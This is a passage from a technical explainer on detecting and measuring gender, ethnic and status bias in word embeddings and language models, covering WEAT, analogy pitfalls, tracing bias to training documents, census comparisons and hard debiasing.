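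Stereotypes specific to one culture are especially easy to miss. In Santiago, Chile, certain surnames are concentrated in a few wealthy neighbourhoods. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, asked eight current language models to guess the schools and universities of people with such surnames. All eight gave these surnames a higher probability of high status than other rare surnames. A practitioner who doesn't know Chile would probably see only a group of Spanish surnames on a map, with no reason to compare them.

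Translating an English test doesn't solve this. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, found several problems in a Spanish version of WEAT. It kept names such as "Amy", which is uncommon in Spanish and sounds upper class. "Firearms" became "arma de fuego", a three-word phrase with no vector of its own. Nearly all the nouns for both science and art, such as "ciencia" (science) and "novela" (novel), were grammatically feminine, and words that share a grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors. The researchers replaced many of these nouns with adjectives that have both masculine and feminine forms.

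An algorithm like the one by Swinger and colleagues can find groups of names that nobody thought to test. Someone who knows the culture still has to recognise that the words it returns are a stereotype.

### Seed words can reverse the result

Bolukbasi and colleagues combined ten pairs of gender words into one direction. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson used each of those pairs separately to score 320 occupations in the Google News embedding (*Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, 2020). They then used kappa to measure the agreement between pairs on whether each occupation leaned male or female. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

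| How the occupation gets its score | Agreement between the ten pairs | Occupations with the same lean for every pair |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in cosine similarity | 0.45 | About a quarter |
| Relational inner product association | 0.42 | About a quarter |
| Lean of the 100 nearest neutral words | 0.29 | Under 15% |

With the relational inner product association, "surgeon" leaned male on the she–he axis and female on the woman–man axis. With cosine similarity on the she–he axis, "surgeon" leaned male but "surgeons" leaned female. Capitalisation also affected the results, with agreement of 0.65 between "she–he" and "She–He" but only 0.03 between "gal–guy" and "Gal–Guy".

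These reversals happen because the ten pairs define similar but not identical directions. The average cosine between two of the directions is 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Two axes 60 degrees apart will place a randomly oriented word vector on opposite sides with a probability of 60/180, or one in three.

Some reversals are harmless, because a word that barely leans either way can change sides after a tiny shift. But many shifts were larger, since changing the pair moved the cosine-based score by more than one standard deviation in 69% of cases. The most reliable findings are for the roughly 80 occupations that leaned the same way for every pair.

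Zhang and colleagues also tested words whose gender is known, such as "lioness" and "rooster", and traits that a psychological questionnaire treats as masculine or feminine, such as "assertive" and "compassionate". The word pair that worked best for one list did not work best for the other. With cosine similarity, woman–man had an agreement of 0.54 with the correct gender of the animals but only 0.07 with the stereotyped gender of the traits. For mother–father, the figures were 0.23 and 0.45. A pair that passes a check on dictionary meanings may therefore be poor at detecting stereotypes.

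The same uncertainty affects comparisons between corpora. Mirzaev and colleagues trained embeddings on different Reddit forums and recalculated DirectBias many times with random samples of the word lists. The politics forum initially looked more biased than the pictures forum, but the difference was probably not significant (p > 0.5). The programming forum was still more biased than the politics forum (p < 0.001). Plotting each score as a range over several word lists would show this difference in reliability.

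Placing words on an axis also gives a result when the axis is a strange choice. Rathore, Dev and colleagues (2021) used VERB, a tool for viewing word vectors before and after debiasing, to draw an axis from "man" and "woman" to "king" and "queen", then placed seven adjectives on it. "Majestic", "fancy" and "important" fell towards the royal end, and "plain", "considerate", "attentive" and "obnoxious" towards the common end. They call this a "royalty bias". But "majestic" is related to royalty by definition, and seven adjectives with no comparison to chance are weak evidence of a prejudice.

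### How analogies can exaggerate bias

The most famous evidence of bias in embeddings is the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker". The usual method for completing "man is to doctor as woman is to ?" gives every word d in the vocabulary the score

cos(d, woman) − cos(d, man) + cos(d, doctor),

and returns the word with the highest score. In practice, most programs exclude the three words in the question, so "doctor" can never be the answer. Nissim, van der Goot and van Noord (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, changed the code to allow them:

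| Question | Input words excluded | Input words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Man is to doctor as woman is to | gynecologist | doctor |
| He is to doctor as she is to | nurse | doctor |
| Man is to computer programmer as woman is to | homemaker | computer programmer |

The original answers therefore don't show that the embedding associates women more with "nurse" than with "doctor", because the program excluded "doctor" as an answer. The answers it gives when input words are allowed aren't evidence that the embedding is unbiased, because the program then also answers that man is to king as woman is to king, and its accuracy on a standard set of analogies falls from 74% to 21%.

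The word nearest to the result of an analogy calculation is usually the input word, because "man" and "woman" have such similar vectors, with a cosine of 0.77 in the Google News embedding. If all vectors have length 1, starting at "computer programmer", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" moves the point by only √(2 − 2 × 0.77), or about 0.68. "Homemaker", whose cosine with "computer programmer" is 0.50, is 1.0 away from "computer programmer".

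Zhang and colleagues argue that the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker" reflects word similarity, not gender bias. The two occupations are much more similar than random pairs of words, whose average cosine is 0.13. The same method completes "man is to apple as woman is to" with "apples", which has nothing to do with gender. But similarity alone doesn't explain why "homemaker" ranked above words that are presumably closer to "computer programmer", such as "programmer". The formula also gives higher scores to words closer to "woman" and lower scores to words closer to "man", so gender probably contributed.

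The formula that Bolukbasi and colleagues used to generate their 150 pairs also rules out repeated words, because a word minus itself is zero. When Nissim and colleagues removed the other restrictions, this formula still completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse". The answer for "man" and "woman" depended on the size of the vocabulary and on the maximum distance allowed between the two words:

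| Vocabulary | Distance limit 0.8 | Distance limit 1.0 | Distance limit 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 words | doctors | nurse | woman |
| 50,000 words | doctors | midwife | woman |
| 100,000 words | gynecologist | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| Full | gynecologist | gynecologist | nurse_midwife |

The original settings were a vocabulary of 50,000 words and a limit of 1.0. "Gynecologist" was just outside that vocabulary because it was the 51,839th most frequent term. It is also a poor example of a stereotype, because the word implies that the patients are women, not that the doctor is.

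The finding that crowd workers saw a stereotype in 29 of the 150 pairs therefore needs to be interpreted with care. The formula could produce "nurse–surgeon" but never "surgeon–surgeon". Bolukbasi and colleagues also listed doctor–nurse as an example of a stereotype in their instructions, which may have encouraged the workers to mark similar pairs.

The other main results in "Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" don't involve choosing a word to complete an analogy. These include the ranking of occupations from "she" to "he", its agreement with people's judgements, the DirectBias score, and the share of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" that is attributed to gender. WEAT doesn't involve choosing a word this way either. All of these still depend on the choice of seed words.

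Selective reporting can exaggerate bias too. Manzini and colleagues published the analogy "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police" in 2019, but Nissim and colleagues found that Manzini's team had accidentally reversed the query. The embedding had returned "police" for Black people. Manzini and colleagues corrected the mistake, but a later version of their paper included the analogy "christian is to familial as muslim is to warzone". When Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce it, "warzone" ranked 7,172nd on average. Anyone who presents an analogy should also show the answers ranked above it.

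### A skew may not reach the product

People usually inspect vectors because they want to prevent harm in an application. This assumes that a more biased embedding leads to a more biased application, which Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested with hundreds of trained models:

1. They trained word2vec and fastText embeddings on Wikipedia or tweets. FastText also uses pieces of words, such as "child" in "childish".
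2. They measured each embedding's bias with WEAT.
3. They trained an application on the embedding and measured how differently it treated two groups.
4. They made the embedding more or less biased, either by removing selected sentences from the corpus or by moving the vectors, and repeated the measurements.
5. They checked whether the two measures rose and fell together.

One application identified whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", a system that associates farmers with men may fail to link "she" to the farmer. The other application detected hate speech in English and Spanish.

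No correlation held across all the tasks and languages. For pronouns, the correlation was moderate and positive when using word2vec, but there was none when using fastText. For hate speech, there was no overall correlation in English and no positive correlation in the combined Spanish results. The choice of embedding method could also reverse the direction of the application's bias. Precision is the share of flagged tweets that were hateful. Before any changes to the vectors, it was 10 points higher for tweets about men than for tweets about women with fastText, but 4 points lower with word2vec.

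Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the two measures had been testing different stereotypes. The WEAT lists covered subjects such as maths and the arts, while the pronoun test was about occupations. Katô and Miyao took word lists from the application tests themselves and repeated the comparison with 45 embeddings. The table gives the range of rank correlations between WEAT and several measures of each application's bias:

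| Application | Standard WEAT lists | Matched lists |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns, stereotyped occupations | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, tweets about men and women | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech, tweets that sound white or African American | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

Matching the word lists to the application made WEAT a good predictor of bias in pronoun resolution but not in hate speech detection. Katô and Miyao suggest that this is because a pronoun system links one word to another, much as WEAT does, whereas a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech. A practitioner should therefore take WEAT's test words from the application, but also test the application itself for bias.

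Matching also matters for language models. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that the correlation between a model's internal gender bias and its application's bias disappeared when the internal measure used a different dataset (r² = 0.025). *Bias after Prompting* (2025) used the same kind of measure for a pre-trained model and its tasks, and found that the model's biases can carry over.

Changing a model's bias and measuring the effect gives stronger evidence than a correlation. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) trained three open language models to give "women" and "men" more equal probabilities as answers to questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" They then used the models to make predictions about credit, employment and income. Reducing the internal bias was associated with fairer predictions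 in most settings, without a significant loss of accuracy. The training questions were about money and work, like the later tasks, so the result supports a link only between associations and decisions on closely related topics.

The Chilean surname experiment found almost no such link. Abdullah X wrote 192 profiles of imaginary applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, and changed only the names. Elite surnames raised the models' estimates of high status by between 6 and 62 percentage points compared with common surnames. But for five of the eight models, the effect on decisions was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. The results for the other three were too uncertain or borderline to show this, and elite surnames had no consistent advantage.

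The correlation between the strength of a model's association and the association's effect on decisions was 0.20. With only eight models, the true correlation could plausibly be between about −0.6 and 0.8, so the experiment doesn't rule out a strong relationship. Each profile also contained detailed evidence about the applicant, which may have limited the surname's effect. The experiment measured the models' answers, not their vectors, but it shows that a model can have a strong stereotype that hardly affects its decisions when good evidence is available.

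### Names at the end of a film review

In other applications, an irrelevant association does affect the output. Packer and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative film reviews, using vectors from one of five embeddings. They then added "reviewed by" and a name to each of the 100 shortest reviews in a separate test set. The names, which should make no difference to whether a review is positive, came from lists of African American, European American, male and female names.

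The average sentiment score differed between groups of names, and the differences depended on the embedding. A control classifier, trained on the same reviews without an embedding, confirmed that the associations with names came from the embeddings, not from the film reviews. The scores probably differed because the classifiers that used embeddings learned which parts of a vector go with praise, and some names' vectors contain more of those parts than others.

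How much the shift matters depends on how the scores are used. It hardly matters to someone choosing a film to watch, but it would be much more serious if a company used the scores to set actors' pay.

Packer and colleagues' other example is an app that suggests replies to messages. It compares the vector for "Did the engineer finish the project?" with those for "Yes he did" and "Yes she did", and suggests the closer reply. The skew in the vectors directly determines the output, as it does in the search for "ceo" described earlier. Inspecting vectors is most informative for products like these. A classifier trained on top of the vectors may ignore a skew or give it more weight, and a practitioner can't tell which from the vectors alone.

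### A clean result can be false reassurance

Packer and colleagues' warning about low WEAT scores also applies to models that nobody has trained to pass the test. WEAT compares the averages of two sets of words, so opposite leans within a set can cancel out. In the invented example used earlier, the scores were 0.768 for "nurse", 0.576 for "receptionist", −0.768 for "engineer" and −0.576 for "mechanic". If a user compares nurse and engineer with receptionist and mechanic, both sets average zero, so the effect size is also zero, although all four occupations lean strongly. A plot of the separate words would show this, which is a good reason to look at the words as well as the score.

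A WEAT score of zero doesn't guarantee a fair application, even when the word lists match. In Katô and Miyao's tests of embeddings with a zero score, F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) still differed by about 0.1 between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. Projection distortion may also hide a skew on a map, and associations can survive debiasing even when the chosen axis looks neutral.

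Inspection is better for finding a bias than for ruling one out. If "nurse" is closer to female words than to male ones with many different sets of seed words, the embedding almost certainly contains that association. If a user finds nothing, the embedding may be fair, or the user may have chosen the wrong groups, unsuitable seed words or a view that hides the bias.

### What users thought of the tools

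WordBias and VERB were evaluated by asking people for their opinions, without a control group. For WordBias, Ghai and colleagues interviewed five academics in computer science, sociology and business for 45 to 60 minutes each. All five had taught or published on algorithmic fairness or intersectionality. The researchers explained the problem, demonstrated the tool with a case study, then asked for comments.

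All five academics found the interface intuitive, although some found it overwhelming at first. One thought it would be faster than rerunning code for every question. They noticed limitations, such as having only two groups on each axis, and most wanted support for contextual embeddings. These comments are useful for improving the tool, but the academics were judging biases that the researchers had already found and chosen to show them.

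Rathore and colleagues collected feedback from seven people who had used VERB. Three had attended a conference tutorial about it, two were computer science students and two were researchers at an industrial laboratory. They had between several hours and a couple of days to explore it. All gave positive feedback, and one of the industrial researchers found that the animations made debiasing easier to understand. But some users didn't know the debiasing methods the tool offers, and one suggested adding videos or links to explain them. Both students said they were worried about bias in their data, so their feedback is weak evidence of whether VERB would alert someone who wasn't worried.

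These evaluations suggest that interested people like the tools and can learn to use them. The evaluations don't show that users avoid false alarms, build fairer products or find more biases than they would with a table of scores. The small evaluation of the first-name tool compared a table with a scatterplot, but it didn't measure decisions about a real product either.

A controlled study could measure this by comparing two groups of practitioners. The researchers would strengthen skews in some embeddings, using Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' methods, and give both groups the same set. One group would use a visualisation and the other a plain list of scores. The researchers could then count how many of the strengthened skews each group found and how many harmless associations it reported as biases, and record whether it chose a different embedding for a product as a result.

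## Tracing an association to its texts and comparing it with the world

A map or an axis can show that an embedding associates "nurse" with "she", but not why. The association could come from a few unusual articles, from a stereotype that many writers share, or from the fact that most nurses are women. To investigate, a practitioner can trace the association to the documents that produced it and compare it with real-world statistics.

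### Estimating what one document contributes

Brunet and colleagues define a document's contribution to a bias as the bias score with the document in the corpus minus the score without it. If an embedding has a WEAT score of 1.140 and would have a score of 1.136 if one article were removed from the corpus, that article contributes 0.004, or about 0.4% of the score.

The obvious way to measure this is to delete the article and train again. With more than a million articles, that would mean more than a million training runs. It would also fail for most articles, because the random numbers used in training change the score from run to run by more than a typical article does. Brunet and colleagues therefore estimate the effect without retraining, using a GloVe embedding:

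1. They train the embedding on the whole corpus and calculate its WEAT score.
2. They count the word pairs in one document and subtract them from the table of co-occurrence counts. This is easy because the table is just the sum of the tables for the separate documents.
3. They estimate how far the vectors of the test words would move if GloVe were fitted to the reduced table.
4. They recalculate the WEAT score with the estimated vectors. The difference from the original score is the document's estimated contribution.
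5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 for every document and rank the results.
6. They remove the highest-ranked documents, train new embeddings from scratch and compare the real change with the estimate.

The third step uses an influence function, a statistical tool for estimating how a fitted model changes when its data changes slightly. GloVe places each vector where the fitting error is lowest, so the slope of the error there is zero. After the subtraction, the lowest point is somewhere else. The slope at the old position shows which way it has moved, and the curvature shows roughly how far:

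new vector ≈ old vector − H⁻¹ (g′ − g),

where g and g′ are the slopes before and after the subtraction and H is a matrix describing the curvature. With a single number instead of a vector, a new slope of 0.06 and a curvature of 3 would move the number down by 0.06 / 3 = 0.02.

For the larger of the two corpora in the study, the full matrix H would have about 86 million rows and as many columns. Brunet and colleagues avoid using this matrix by assuming that the neighbour-vectors stay fixed. Each word then has its own 200-by-200 matrix, and the program needs to update only the test words that occur in the document.

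### Testing the estimates by retraining

The study used two corpora and two tests. One test measured whether science words are more closely associated with male words and arts words with female words. The other measured whether words for musical instruments are more closely associated with pleasant words than words for weapons are. The ± figures are standard deviations across training runs.

| | Simple English Wikipedia | *New York Times*, 1987–2007 |
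|---|---|---|
| Articles | 29,344 | 1,412,846 |
| Words | 17 million | 976 million |
| Effect size, science and arts | 0.96 ± 0.15 | 1.14 ± 0.12 |
| Effect size, instruments and weapons | 0.11 ± 0.21 | 1.32 ± 0.06 |
| Fit between estimated and real scores (r²), science and arts | 0.986 | 0.995 |
| Fit between estimated and real scores (r²), instruments and weapons | 0.993 | 0.997 |

An r² of 1 would be a perfect fit. Brunet and colleagues removed 40 sets of documents that the method had picked out, and the score changed significantly for 38 of them. When they removed 36 random sets, it changed significantly for only two, about what chance would produce.

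The retraining confirms the estimates for sets of at least ten documents, but not for single articles. The method underestimated the change when removing a set was enough to reverse the bias, but it still ranked the sets correctly.

A simpler method, which recalculates WEAT from a table of weighted word counts, was much worse at finding influential documents. Removing the ten Wikipedia articles it ranked highest cut the science and arts score by 4%, compared with 40% for the influence method. This is further evidence that indirect links between words matter. Some of the most influential *New York Times* articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, only related words.

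A small fraction of the articles in a corpus can account for an entire bias score. Removing 1,000 *New York Times* articles, 0.07% of the corpus, reversed the gender skew in the GloVe embedding. The article ranking made for GloVe also worked for word2vec, where removing the top 10,000 articles reduced the effect size from 1.35 to 0.11.

### Reading the articles at the top of the list

Most of the 50 *New York Times* articles that most influenced the association of science with men did so in the direction their content suggests. Those that increased it included obituaries of male astronomers and "60 New Members Elected to Academy of Sciences", a list of almost all men. Those that reduced it included interviews with female doctors and scientists. The second most influential of these was "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky", about unequal pay and recognition.

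Harald Korneliussen commented on Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a 2016 blog post by Narayanan, one of WEAT's designers. He feared that a text discussing the association between men and programming would only strengthen it, even if the text was a complaint. The astronomy article had the opposite effect, presumably because it put female words near scientific ones. An article's effect may therefore depend less on whether it criticises a stereotype than on which words it puts together.

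The list also showed that rare words can have too much influence on the test. Many of the top articles were about astronomy or contained "hers", and "astronomy" and "hers" were the rarest words in their respective lists. A rare word's vector is learned from few occurrences, so a handful of articles can move it a long way. The logarithm of a word's frequency accounted for 83% of the variation in how much the removals affected its position. WEAT gives every word in a list equal weight, so a shift in "astronomy" counts as much as a shift in "science". Someone who finds one rare word behind a high score should recalculate the score without it before attributing the bias to the newspaper.

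A text that strengthens an association isn't necessarily prejudiced. An obituary of a male astronomer can be accurate and fair and still strengthen the association between men and astronomy. A sentence can even link men to a job without describing a man who does it. *Sexist textbooks* (2024), an analysis of 1,255 schoolbooks, gives the example "he went to the doctor", which a simple count treats as evidence of a male doctor. Anyone tracing a skew therefore needs to read the passages as well as the ranking.

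Tracing takes much more computation for large language models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, reports that retraining to check one set of estimates took about 5,700 hours on graphics processors, or nearly eight months on a single processor. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) offers a method that needs less computation. It adjusts two versions of a model in opposite directions and compares how well they predict the training texts. Its estimates agreed strongly with the results of retraining. But *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one family of methods may give an incomplete view, and that someone could pick whichever method supports their claim. A company disputing where its model learned a stereotype would have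 a motive to do this.

### Four possible sources of a skew

A list of influential articles doesn't show whether their content reflects the world, the writers or the way someone assembled the corpus. Different checks help to separate these explanations:

| Possible source | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| A real difference in the world | Compare the skew with statistics for the same place and period | Words with larger real differences have larger skews |
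| A stereotype held by writers | Compare the skew with people's ratings of stereotypes, after allowing for the statistics | The skew follows the ratings where they depart from the statistics |
| The choice of texts | Train on another collection, or add up the documents' contributions by publisher, year or section | The skew shrinks in the other collection, or comes mostly from a few sources |
| Noise from rare words or training | Count the words, then retrain with new random numbers and another method | The skew changes sign or disappears |

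Noise is the best explanation to rule out first, because a skew that vanishes when the program runs again needs no further explanation. The Wikipedia score for instruments and weapons, 0.11 ± 0.21, could easily be zero. Noise may also explain why word2vec lacks the preference for young people's names that GloVe shows. Caliskan and colleagues point out that this test uses few names, all fairly rare in the Google News corpus.

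The training method can also change the strength of associations. *Model Choices Influence Attributive Word Associations* (2020) trained five kinds of embedding on the same texts and found that skip-gram produced more distinct clusters of words than CBOW. But word2vec trained on news and GloVe trained on web pages largely associate the same occupations with men or women, so neither the algorithm nor the choice between those corpora explains most of that pattern.

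Two English collections can still share the same gaps. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* (2023) applied WEAT to Wikipedia text in 82 languages and web text in 75, and found stronger gender stereotypes in richer and more individualistic countries. Part of this variation may come from the researchers' translations of the English word lists, since translation can cause problems like those in the Spanish version of WEAT.

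### Occupations and employment figures

To separate a real difference from a stereotype, researchers need figures from outside the text. Caliskan and colleagues used 2015 US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for the percentage of women in 50 occupations. They scored each occupation by subtracting its average similarity to eight male words from its average similarity to eight female words, then dividing the difference by the standard deviation of all sixteen similarities. The correlation of 0.90 mentioned earlier means that a linear relationship with the percentage of women accounts for 81% of the variation in the scores.

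The test was repeated with first names that both men and women use, such as Kelly and Taylor. The names' association with women in the embedding had a correlation of 0.84 with the percentage of women among people with each name, even though the census figures dated from 1990.

These correlations are unusually high, and the selection of words may have raised them. GloVe has no vectors for phrases, so Caliskan and colleagues shortened "chemical engineer" to "engineer" and left out occupations that had no suitable single word. They also removed the 20% of names, such as "Will", whose vectors were least similar to those of other names. Rekabsaz and colleagues found weaker correlations for occupations in their embeddings of Wikipedia.

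Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, made the same kind of comparison for the Google News embedding. They averaged the word vectors for each gender, then subtracted an occupation's distance to the female average from its distance to the male average, so a positive score means the occupation is closer to the female average. They converted the share of women in each occupation, p, to log(p / (1 − p)), which is zero for an evenly divided occupation.

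The share of women in an occupation accounted for 46% of the variation in the scores (r² = 0.46, a correlation of about 0.68). The fitted line also passed through zero, so occupations divided evenly between men and women had no measurable skew on average. If writers had made every job seem more male than it is, the line would have missed zero.

Garg and colleagues then tested whether stereotypes explained anything more, using gender stereotype ratings that Bolukbasi and colleagues had collected from crowd workers for a smaller set of occupations. Separately, the ratings accounted for 66% of the variation in the embedding and the employment figures for 41%. In a model that included both, the ratings were still highly significant (p < 0.00001) and the employment figures were not significant (p > 0.2). When an occupation leaned further towards women in the embedding than its workforce would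 predict, people also tended to rate it as more female than its workforce would predict (correlation 0.65).

The embedding therefore matches people's stereotypes more closely than it matches the workforce. The workforce may still influence the embedding. People partly base their stereotypes on the jobs they see men and women doing, so the ratings already contain much of the information in the employment figures. The figures were also for 2015, while the news articles came from a range of years.

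### A century of text

Garg and colleagues then used a separate embedding for each decade of American books and other texts. In every decade from 1910 to 1990, the gender skew of occupations in the embeddings correlated significantly with census figures. The relationship was also stable, with a score of −0.05 corresponding to a workforce that was about 12% female whichever decade the text came from. Occupations leaned male on average throughout, but the lean shrank steadily from the 1950s to the 1990s as women's share of the jobs grew.

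Adjectives have no census, so the researchers compared 230 of them with ratings that psychologists had collected in 1977 and 1990. The embeddings for the 1970s and 1990s agreed significantly with the ratings from the same period. This gives some support to the results for earlier decades, when nobody collected ratings:

- "Hysterical" was among the five adjectives most associated with women in 1920 but was outside the top 100 by 1990.
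- Words about intelligence, such as "logical", moved towards women after the 1960s. Words about appearance showed no significant trend.
- In 1910 the adjectives most associated with Asian surnames, compared with White ones, included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel". By 1990 they included "passive", "complacent" and "sensitive".

Individual words are less reliable than these broad movements. Garg and colleagues caution against relying on the rank of a single word, and note that in the Google News embedding "hysterical" is still more strongly associated with women than "emotional" is. Printed text from 1910 may not represent what most people thought at the time. The study also leaves out Black Americans, because it identified ethnic groups by surname and the surname lists for Black and White Americans were almost identical.

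### Why an accurate association can still be unfair

Suppose that nine in ten nurses are women, and that the gender skew of "nurse" in an embedding matches this figure. A hospital that uses the embedding to rank applicants for a nursing job would still treat men unfairly. The statistic is useful for guessing the gender of an unknown nurse, but the hospital wants to know who would be good at the job, and it can judge that from each applicant's qualifications.

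The figures may also record earlier unfairness. If hospitals used to turn away men who applied to be nurses, fewer men entered the job, and a system that learned from the result would continue the pattern. Caliskan and colleagues note that some of the true associations in their data reflect historical injustice.

A mismatch with statistics doesn't show whether an association is harmful either. No official statistics show that flowers are pleasant, but few people would object to that association. *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (Ferrer, Such and Criado, 2019) distinguishes bias, a deviation from some standard, from discrimination, which puts people at a disadvantage. Whether an association leads to discrimination depends on the application.

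### When a skew grows

Even an association that is accurate in the corpus can become exaggerated in the embedding. For example, words can become more gendered than they were in the text. Ethayarajh and colleagues measured this for skip-gram using their relational inner product association. On average, most words were no more gendered in the embedding than in the text, but training did amplify the associations of words with a gender stereotype, the words that matter most for bias.

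An application can greatly amplify a skew by turning a difference of degree into a choice between two words. Turkish has one pronoun, "o", for both "he" and "she". In 2016, Google Translate translated the Turkish for "o is a doctor" and "o is a nurse" as "He is a doctor" and "She is a nurse". In a 2016 draft of their paper, Caliskan and colleagues report testing all 50 occupations from their employment comparison. Google Translate used "he" for most and "she" for about a quarter, and the skew of the occupation's vector predicted the choice almost perfectly.

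If 60% of the people in an occupation are men, a translator that always picks the likelier pronoun will refer to everyone in it as "he", even though each choice is the best single guess. Rankings have the same problem, since a tiny preference for "John" could put every John above every Mary in the imagined search for doctoral students.

A practitioner can detect amplification by measuring the same quantity at each stage, such as the share of women among real doctors, doctors in the corpus, and doctors in the application's output. If the share is lower in the output than in the corpus, correcting the corpus alone may not be enough.

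The gap can also widen over time. Caliskan and colleagues point out that companies often stop a system from learning once it is in use, so it could keep an old association after society has changed. Its output may also end up in the text that later models learn from.

### Should vectors reflect the way people write?

These findings don't resolve the disagreement about what to do with an embedding that accurately reflects ordinary usage. Bolukbasi and colleagues describe, but don't share, the view that bias in embeddings merely reflects bias in society, so people should change society and leave the vectors alone.

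The census comparisons are good evidence for part of this view. An embedding whose associations track women's employment across most of a century is a valuable record. Editing it won't change who gets hired as a nurse, and could make inequality easier to overlook. Historians also need the original associations. If someone had removed gender from the 1920 vectors, nobody could have used them to discover that "hysterical" was associated with women. James Zou, who worked on both the Bolukbasi and the Garg papers, similarly suggested to Stanford News (2018) that researchers can study the stereotypes in embeddings instead of removing them.

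But a search engine also affects the society it records, because it influences who gets noticed and can amplify the stereotypes it learned. Bolukbasi and colleagues reply that less biased software could help reduce bias in society in a small way, and that machine learning should at least not make it worse. People can change a copy of the vectors for a product and still study the original or work to change hiring.

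Bolukbasi and colleagues accept that gender associations may be useful statistics in some applications, but they recommend erring on the side of neutrality and using debiased vectors as much as possible. This is a sensible default when the people who publish an embedding can't know who will use it. A developer who builds a tool for ranking applicants may never have heard of WEAT, and the applicants can't find out why they ranked low. A historian who needs the associations will notice if they have been removed and can go back to the original vectors.

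In their 2016 draft, Caliskan and colleagues are sceptical of this approach for three main reasons. First, someone has to decide which associations are prejudices, and the answer varies between cultures and over time. For example, they found that embeddings reproduce the stigma attached to mental illness, and they ask who should decide whether to correct it. Second, prejudice can return through other words that stand in for the group. Third, removing the associations also removes information about the world from the system.

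Caliskan and colleagues write that "bias is meaning", using "bias" for any learned association, including harmless ones. A person can know that most nurses are women and still treat a male applicant fairly. They want software to work the same way, keeping what it has learned but following separate rules about how to use it. In their example, a program that estimates from old job advertisements whether more men or women did a job needs the stereotypes, but a program that judges today's applicants should not act on them.

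The computer scientist Hal Daumé III questioned the slogan in a comment on the Princeton CITP post. He accepted that "doctor" is correlated with men but doubted that being male is part of what the word means. Joanna Bryson, one of the paper's authors, answered that a term's meaning is the set of expectations people have about its use, though she conceded that calling all bias "meaning" might go too far. On Daumé's view, debiasing the vector for "doctor" could remove the correlation with men and keep the definition, whereas on Bryson's view it would also remove some of the word's meaning.

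The practical objection is stronger, because rules about what a system may do protect applicants only if someone writes them and they work. According to the draft, its approach has no straightforward algorithm and needs a long-term research programme. The version published in 2017 drops the section criticising debiasing and recommends spelling out acceptable behaviour, for example with mathematical definitions of non-discrimination. A company that ranks applicants now can test its rankings against such a definition, whether or not it has changed the vectors. If it has no such test and leaves the associations in place, this approach doesn't protect its applicants.

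## Removing a group direction, and what survives

A company can try to remove stereotypes from its embedding by editing the vectors, without changing the corpus. The best-known methods target the gender direction. Afterwards, a chart drawn along that direction looks balanced, but words that were biased towards the same gender mostly stay close together.

### Subtracting one direction

The simplest remedy, linear projection, subtracts the part of each vector that lies along the group direction. If v is a vector of length 1 along that direction and x is a word's vector, the new vector is

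x′ = x − (v · x)v.

The product v · x is the word's position on the axis, so the formula moves the word to position zero and leaves its components at right angles to the axis unchanged. In the invented example, the direction from "he" to "she" is (−1, 0, 0) and "nurse" is at position 0.48. Subtracting 0.48 × (−1, 0, 0) from (−0.48, 0.6, 0.64) leaves (0, 0.6, 0.64).

Dev and Phillips (2019), in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, removed the gender direction from every word in a GloVe embedding of Wikipedia, including "he" and "she". The WEAT effect size for gender, careers and family fell from 1.62 to 1.23, or to 1.22 when they computed the direction from ten male and ten female first names instead of word pairs. These are still large effects for an embedding that no longer has the chosen direction.

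The method can use names for groups that have no word pairs like "he" and "she". Dev and Phillips found a direction using half of a list of European American and African American names, removed it, and tested the other half. The difference in how strongly the two groups' names were associated with positive and negative words fell from 1.80 to 0.43. For names typical of young and old people, it fell only from 0.92 to 0.70. Testing on different names shows that the effect extends beyond the names that defined the direction.

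### Hard debiasing

Projecting every word also removes the gender of "queen", which is part of the word's definition. Hard debiasing, the method that Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed, avoids this by treating gendered and neutral words differently:

1. It finds the gender direction from the ten word pairs described earlier. The method also allows several directions at once, but the paper used one.
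2. It neutralises every word that should have no gender, such as "nurse", by subtracting the word's component along the direction and scaling the vector back to length 1.
3. It equalises pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", so that the two words differ only in gender.

Equalising is necessary because the words in a pair can differ in other ways. "Babysit" is much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", and part of that difference could remain after "babysit" has lost its own gender component. For each pair, the program averages the two vectors and removes the gender component from the average, which gives a vector ν. The new vectors are

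ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) v for the female word and ν − √(1 − ‖ν‖²) v for the male word.

Suppose "grandmother" is (−0.48, 0.64, 0.6) and "grandfather" is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The neutralised vector for "nurse" has a similarity of 0.875 with "grandmother" and 0.547 with "grandfather", even though its gender component is zero. Equalising moves the pair to (−0.626, 0.72, 0.3) and (0.626, 0.72, 0.3), and "nurse" then has a similarity of 0.711 with both.

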